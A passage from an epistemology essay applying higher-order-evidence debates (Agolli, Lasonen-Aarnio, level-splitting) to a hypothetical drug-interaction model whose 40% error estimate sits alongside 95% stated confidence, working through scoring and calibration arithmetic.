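The drug model's 40% error estimate is less specific than the evaluator's warning, because it applies equally to all the model's answers about drug interactions. By that estimate, most of those answers are still likely to be true. If 60 of 100 answers are correct, and each correct answer earns a point while each wrong one loses a point, keeping all of them scores +20 and withdrawing all of them scores zero. The threshold for keeping an answer is a likelihood ratio of only 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, which even a completely uninformative signal exceeds, since its ratio is 1. By this measure, the error estimate gives the model no reason to withdraw its answers.

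Evidence that the model is unreliable may still give it a reason to lower its confidence. Agolli's example is about whether to keep a conclusion or give it up, so it doesn't show that a model may stay 95% confident. If the model can't tell its better answers from its worse ones, it would get a better squared-error score by lowering its confidence in all of them to 60%. Keeping 95% confidence then shows a bad disposition by Lasonen-Aarnio's standard, even when the answer is well supported.

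A good signal could justify 95% confidence in some answers. Suppose the questions are yes-or-no, and the signal accompanies 21 of the 60 correct answers but only one of the 40 wrong ones. The model can then be 95% confident in the 22 answers that have the signal and 50% confident in the other 78, half of which are correct. These credences imply an overall error rate of 40%, so the model can accept its error estimate without incoherence or akrasia. If the warning about the two medicines is among the 22, the model is entitled to its confidence without any appeal to level-splitting.

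One answer can't show whether a model has this disposition or would have been just as confident whatever it had said. An experimenter would have to test whether its confidence was lower on the answers it was likely to get wrong. On the medical exam questions described earlier, models' token probabilities predicted their errors better than their stated confidence did. If the drug model is like those models, it may have some of the information it needs to tell its likely errors from its correct answers, but its stated 95% doesn't reflect that information.
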